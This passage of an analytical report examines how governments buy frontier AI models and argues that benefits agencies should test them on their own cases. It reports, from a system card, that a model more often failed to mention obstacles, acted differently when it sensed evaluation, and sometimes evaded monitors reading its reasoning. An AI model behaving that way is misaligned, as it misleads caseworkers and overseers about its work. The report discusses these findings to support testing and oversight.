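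HMRC says the training stresses human oversight wherever the department uses AI, according to Computer Weekly. Oversight matters more at a tax authority than in most offices because some licence holders may work on individual taxpayers' cases. An estimate of hours saved doesn't measure how many errors in those cases reviewers would catch.

Other buyers moved more slowly. The Department for Business and Trade took back participants' Copilot licences when its pilot ended, and in August 2025 it was still assessing whether Copilot was worth the money. The Australian Treasury let participants keep their licences. The UK's Government Digital Service said the results of its coding trial would not influence procurement.

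Microsoft has described the Australian results more strongly than the evaluators did. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot delivers productivity gains with Australian public servants*, Puthucode wrote for the company that the evaluation showed "significant productivity gains". The evaluators had reported gains that users perceived, and had warned that self-assessment could overestimate or underestimate them.

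Neither the Government Digital Service nor the Department for Business and Trade published a minimum time saving or a maximum error rate that Copilot had to meet. The Australian Treasury came closest with its figure of 13 minutes a week, but the evaluation in which it calculated that figure did not measure the time saved.

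## Government-wide purchases of frontier models

HMRC ran a pilot before it bought Copilot for tens of thousands of staff. In August 2025 the US government offered frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, to the entire federal workforce for a nominal price, and left each agency to find out afterwards how well they did its work. The US announcements cover price, access and training, but none gives an error rate for a government task.

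### A dollar per agency

The General Services Administration (GSA) began by adding Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT to its catalogue of approved products with pre-negotiated prices. In its announcement, GSA said it was focused on models that "prioritize truthfulness, accuracy, transparency, and freedom from ideological bias". *US adds OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic to list of approved AI vendors* (Davis, 2025) cites a report that GSA had assessed the companies on security and performance. GSA's announcement doesn't describe that assessment or any minimum score that models had to reach.

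GSA then signed discount agreements under OneGov, a programme in which the government buys technology as a single customer. On 6 August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could buy a year of ChatGPT Enterprise, with training materials, for $1. Six days later, GSA (2025) offered Claude to all three branches of government on similar terms. ChatGPT Enterprise had previously cost $191 per user per year, according to a GSA spokesperson quoted in the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

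Buyers would probably have had to justify paying $191,000, but at $1 they have little reason to ask for proof. The deals also came weeks before M-25-22, the federal buying rule, began to cover new contracts. M-25-21 still required each agency to test its high-impact uses, but GSA's agreements gave agencies no test results to start from.

Laura Stanton, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, defends the approach in a later GSA release, saying that agencies wanted to try new technology before committing to a lengthy acquisition. Her argument is reasonable, because a year of low prices can serve as a large pilot. It would be stronger if GSA had used the year to collect error rates before prices rose.

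Prices have now risen. A new agreement lets agencies buy ChatGPT at a 50% discount from October 2026 until the end of 2028, paying according to how much text the model processes. OpenAI must give GSA data on usage and cost savings, and OpenAI and GSA will assess progress after a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). The published summary doesn't mention data on errors.

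GSA says its AI agreements save about $1.4 billion across roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee, around twice the old price of a ChatGPT licence, so the total presumably counts several products. GSA's release doesn't explain the calculation. If GSA only subtracts the price paid from the earlier price, an employee who never opens the tool adds as much to the savings as one who uses it every day.

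The 2026 agreements also let state and local governments buy at a discount. States decide claims for food stamps and unemployment benefits, so this could bring frontier models into a lot of consequential work. But M-25-21 doesn't bind states, so a state benefits office could buy a model at the federal price without doing the testing that the memo requires of federal agencies.

### What GSA tests on USAi

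GSA does test the models on USAi, its platform where agencies can try several models. Officials told FedScoop (*GSA to unveil USAi*) that each model goes through three evaluations before agencies can use it. The first covers safety, such as whether the model produces hate speech. The second measures how well it answers questions. In the third, testers try to make it fail. Agency administrators can see GSA's evaluations and choose a model by cost, speed, usability or sensitivity to bias.

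One central office can evaluate models more cheaply than dozens of agencies can, but its results can't replace a test on an agency's own task. The platform's dashboards can't replace that test either, since GSA says they track performance, usage and the maturity of adoption.

USAi began charging agencies in September 2026. In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026), Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, argues that the platform saves agencies months of approvals and lengthy trials, which fast progress in AI can make pointless. GSA handles the purchasing and testing so that teams "can just rapidly turn the key". That is enough for drafting emails, but an agency that adopted a model for a high-impact use without doing its own test would probably break the federal rule.

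A partnership announced in March 2026 could narrow this gap. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology that evaluates AI models, is to help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and run hands-on tests "within real federal workflows". GSA and CAISI also plan to write evaluation guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Tests in real workflows would be much closer to what a benefits agency needs, provided GSA publishes the error rates along with the checklists.

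### Contracts won and lost on other grounds

The Defense Department made its own deals in summer 2025. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and Google, OpenAI and xAI reached similar agreements. Nextgov/FCW reported in July 2026 that GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users. Press Rundown mentions no performance test for the Anthropic contract, which ended because of a dispute over permitted uses.

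Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the government labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that all federal agencies were ordered to stop using its technology.

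Two courts then ruled differently, on separate legal grounds. On 27 August a judge in California blocked the order to agencies and the wider measures against the company, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another designation by two votes to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Testing Claude's current output could not have settled that concern, because it was about what the company might do later.

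A month after the appeal ruling, GSA signed a new agreement giving agencies 40% off Claude. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) describes the agreement as following OpenAI's lead on pricing. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) reports that about 500 federal, state and local bodies use Claude. One part of the government was removing Claude while another was negotiating a discount on it, and neither cited an error rate to justify its decision.

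An agency may have good reasons unrelated to accuracy for dropping a supplier. But if it does so suddenly, it loses the value of any tests it has run on that supplier's model, since results for Claude don't apply to Gemini. An agency that depends on a model for casework would be wise to keep a second one tested and ready.

The UK has taken a looser approach. It signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025, setting out plans to work together on AI in public services. These aren't purchase contracts, so the companies didn't have to pass a test on public tasks before signing. Departments buy models separately, often inside another supplier's product. For example, the Home Office gets the OpenAI model behind its asylum tools through Microsoft's cloud. It piloted those tools in 2024, before the OpenAI memorandum.

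### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

An executive order of July 2025 requires US agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, whatever the models are used for. That December, OMB told agencies in memorandum M-26-04 to write the principles into contracts and to obtain documents from suppliers, including a model or system card.

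The truth-seeking principle is the closest thing to an accuracy requirement that applies to all purchases, but it concerns honest answers to factual questions and sets no maximum error rate. A model could satisfy it and still omit important evidence from a claimant's file.

GSA's standard contract clause for AI, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026, drops most of the language about neutrality. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that suppliers must now make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and that the models must acknowledge uncertainty. The government can run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". It can also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to performance problems.

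Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and called the original requirement unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but told Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’* that she doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. The vagueness also matters to a benefits agency, because bias in casework usually means more errors for some groups of claimants than for others, and a test for ideological content wouldn't detect that.

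The right to test is more valuable than the neutrality language. Under the June draft, the government could run unannounced tests using its own benchmarks, which it would not have to disclose in advance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. But the clause does not require agencies to test, and Will reports no error rate that would lead to suspension.

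### What a buyer can read before testing

A buyer seeking evidence about a frontier model can start with its system card, the developer's report on its own tests and the risks it found. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The table lists four results that bear on casework, from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and from the system card as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

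| Result, compared with the previous model | What it bears on | What a benefits agency would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| In two tests, it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file | Accuracy, and severity if the file was decisive | How often it stays silent when a medical report is missing from a claim |
| It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks | Downstream harm | Whether it would act improperly in the agency's own case system |
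| It showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated | How far to trust the other results | Whether it works as carefully on real claims |
| In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning | Human review | Whether reviewers can rely on its written reasoning |

The first result is the most worrying for casework. Suppose a claimant's form mentions a hospital stay, but the hospital's report is missing from the file. A careful caseworker would ask for it. A model that writes a fluent summary without mentioning the gap could cause a wrongful refusal, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

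OpenAI also says that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. An agency that uses the same model through another product may not have those instructions, so it can't assume the same improvement. The agency could write similar instructions and test whether they work on claims.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result, but it chose and scored the tests itself, and none of the four results is an error rate on a public body's cases.

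Government institutes provide evidence from outside the company, but they often study different risks. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards and had mistakenly given them extra starting access. A buyer should take this result seriously before connecting such a model to a case system, but it doesn't help predict how well the model will summarise an asylum interview.

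Public benchmarks, which score many models on the same questions, are better for comparing general ability. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third overall in November 2026. A buyer could sensibly use such a ranking to exclude weak models, but choosing among the top three for a particular kind of case requires testing them on cases of that kind.

### A model with no single purpose

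A general model has no single intended purpose to test, which is also why device rules fit it poorly. A benefits officer can use the same licence to polish an email, summarise a medical file, compare two doctors' opinions and draft a refusal letter. A good result on one of these tasks is little evidence of how well the model will do the others.

Under a government-wide agreement, offices use the same model, but each writes its own instructions. Evidence gathered with one set of instructions may not apply to another, even for the same task, because new instructions can change the error rate, as Asgari and colleagues found with clinical notes.

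Before an agency can test each consequential use separately, it has to find those uses. Usage data, which OpenAI already has to report to GSA, could help. If GSA asked for a breakdown by type of task, with personal details removed, agencies could see where staff had started to use a general assistant on people's cases and test the most common of those uses first. But classifying staff prompts raises privacy problems, and some casework would look like ordinary summarising.

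### A test of last month's model

Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth new model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). New releases don't always replace earlier ones, but an agency that needs two months to gather cases, run a test and mark the results could easily find that its staff have moved to a model it hasn't tested.

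Buyers have treated rapid changes to models as an advantage. GSA's first Claude agreement promised access to Anthropic's frontier models "with continuous updates". Newer models are usually better overall but can still get worse at one thing, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the two tests on obstacles despite improving on average.

The new GSA clause requires suppliers to report, within seven calendar days, any material change that makes the model's output materially worse or less truthful, increases its bias or weakens its safeguards. This is a real improvement on no notice, but if the notice comes a week after the change, an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year will already have used the altered model on about 1,900 of them. The supplier also has to recognise that performance has fallen, and it can't know that a new version that is better at almost everything has begun to overlook handwritten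 notes in disability files.

An agency could instead ask the supplier to keep the tested version available until the agency has checked the next one. It would go without improvements in the meantime, and developers eventually retire old models. This would work much like the change control plans that device makers agree on with the FDA, except that the agency would run the tests.

Retesting needn't take as long as the first test. In the first round, experts can list the facts that a good summary of each past case must contain. Reviewers can then check each later version's summaries for those facts, though they would still have to look for invented statements. The list may also make automated checking more practical. The checkers that Fox and colleagues tested were poor at noticing omissions, but looking for a named fact is easier than working out what is missing. The agency would have to keep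 the cases secret and replace some of them regularly.

### Agents and the limits of checking the final text

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching files, filling in forms and sending messages. In a disability claim, it might gather the records, request a missing report, apply the eligibility rules and draft the decision letter. A small error rate at each step can add up:

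*chance of a run with no errors = (1 − error rate per step)^(number of steps)*

An agent with a 1% error rate per step has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of completing 20 steps without an error, so nearly one run in five would contain at least one. The true share could be lower, because agents often correct their own mistakes, or higher if one mistake leads to others.

A reviewer who reads only the letter may miss these errors. If the agent searched for records under a misspelt name and found nothing, the letter could accurately state that the file contains no hospital records. Other errors, such as sending a message to the wrong claimant, leave no trace in the letter.

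To find such errors, an agency needs a log of the agent's actions, including the files it opened, the searches it ran and the messages it sent. The agent's written reasoning is a weaker substitute, given the finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The agency should also check the final state of its systems, for example whether the agent changed a record it had no reason to touch.

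An agency could easily test for the problem OpenAI found by planting obstacles in past claims. For example, it could take 59 claims, remove a medical report that each claim form mentions, and see whether the agent points out the gap. If the agent does so every time, the agency can be 95% confident that the agent would fail to point out the gap in fewer than 5% of similar cases. Checking each result might take a minute, so most of the work would be preparing the files. They should look exactly like live claims, because a model may behave more carefully than usual if a file looks like a test.

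### Remedies and their costs

The table compares the main remedies. Its estimates assume that an expert takes ten minutes to check a case and half an hour to prepare one for a shared test set.

| Remedy | Who supports it | Rough cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test each consequential use on the agency's own cases | OMB requires testing before high-impact uses | 50 hours for 299 cases | Covers one use and one version |
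| Retest each new version | GSA repeats its tests on USAi, and OMB encourages standards for updates | 17 hours for a quick check of 100 cases | Can miss a small decline |
| Limit staff to tested uses | VA's inspectors asked for a definition of permitted clinical uses | Little money, but staff lose some useful applications | Staff may switch to unapproved tools |
| Share government test sets | GSA and CAISI plan common guidelines and checklists, a first step | 3,000 hours for 20 common tasks with 299 cases each | Cases can leak, and local rules differ |

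A 100-case check is enough to catch a serious decline. If a new version makes a serious error in 3% of cases, reviewers have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one in the sample. If they find one, they can run the full test. The check would miss smaller declines, so the agency should also run the full test from time to time.

Shared test sets look like the best value. At $60 an hour, 3,000 hours of expert time would cost $180,000, or about 0.01% of what GSA says its AI agreements have saved. Removing personal details, securing the files and keeping them up to date would add to the cost. Even $1.8 million, ten times as much, would be a small expense for the federal government, and states could use the results too.

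Limits on use are the hardest to enforce, because a general AI office assistant will summarise a medical file just as it would a meeting. An agency could block the assistant from opening case files and offer a tested version inside the case system instead. Suppliers' own limits are no substitute for these controls. Anthropic's conditions concerned weapons and surveillance, not the quality of casework, and an early draft of the GSA clause would have let the government use a supplier's system "for any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

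### What waiting costs

Testing delays a tool's benefits as well as its harms. If a model would help caseworkers find evidence they now overlook, every week without it means more wrongful refusals. Palmer's complaint about lengthy trials is strongest in such cases, and it has become stronger as models have improved. The 44% error rate among food stamp denials suggests that existing decisions can leave plenty of room for improvement.

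A hypothetical example shows how long a delay this argument can justify avoiding. An agency decides 100,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 3,000 people. A new tool might prevent 1,000 of these wrong refusals a year, or it might add 2,000 because caseworkers trust summaries that leave things out. Without a test, the agency would take a year to notice the increase.

A six-week test would lead to about 115 wrongful refusals if the tool turned out to be good and would prevent 2,000 if it turned out to be bad, so the agency would have to be about 95% sure that the tool was good to justify skipping the test. A year-long trial would lead to 1,000 wrongful refusals if the tool was good, so the agency would be right to skip it if it was more than about 67% sure.

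These figures depend on both tests giving the right answer, and a short test may not. They also give every wrongful refusal the same weight, although some people can appeal and others can't wait for the money. Still, the two thresholds are far enough apart to support a short test of each version rather than a long trial of a model that its developer may replace before the trial ends.

The agency can further reduce the harm from waiting by running the tool on current claims during the six weeks and showing its output only to a separate team. Caseworkers would decide each claim as usual. Before any refusal went out, the team would check whether the tool had found evidence the caseworker had missed, and return the claim if it had. Some claimants would then benefit from the tool before the agency had decided whether to buy it, and the tool's mistakes would be less likely to cause a refusal.
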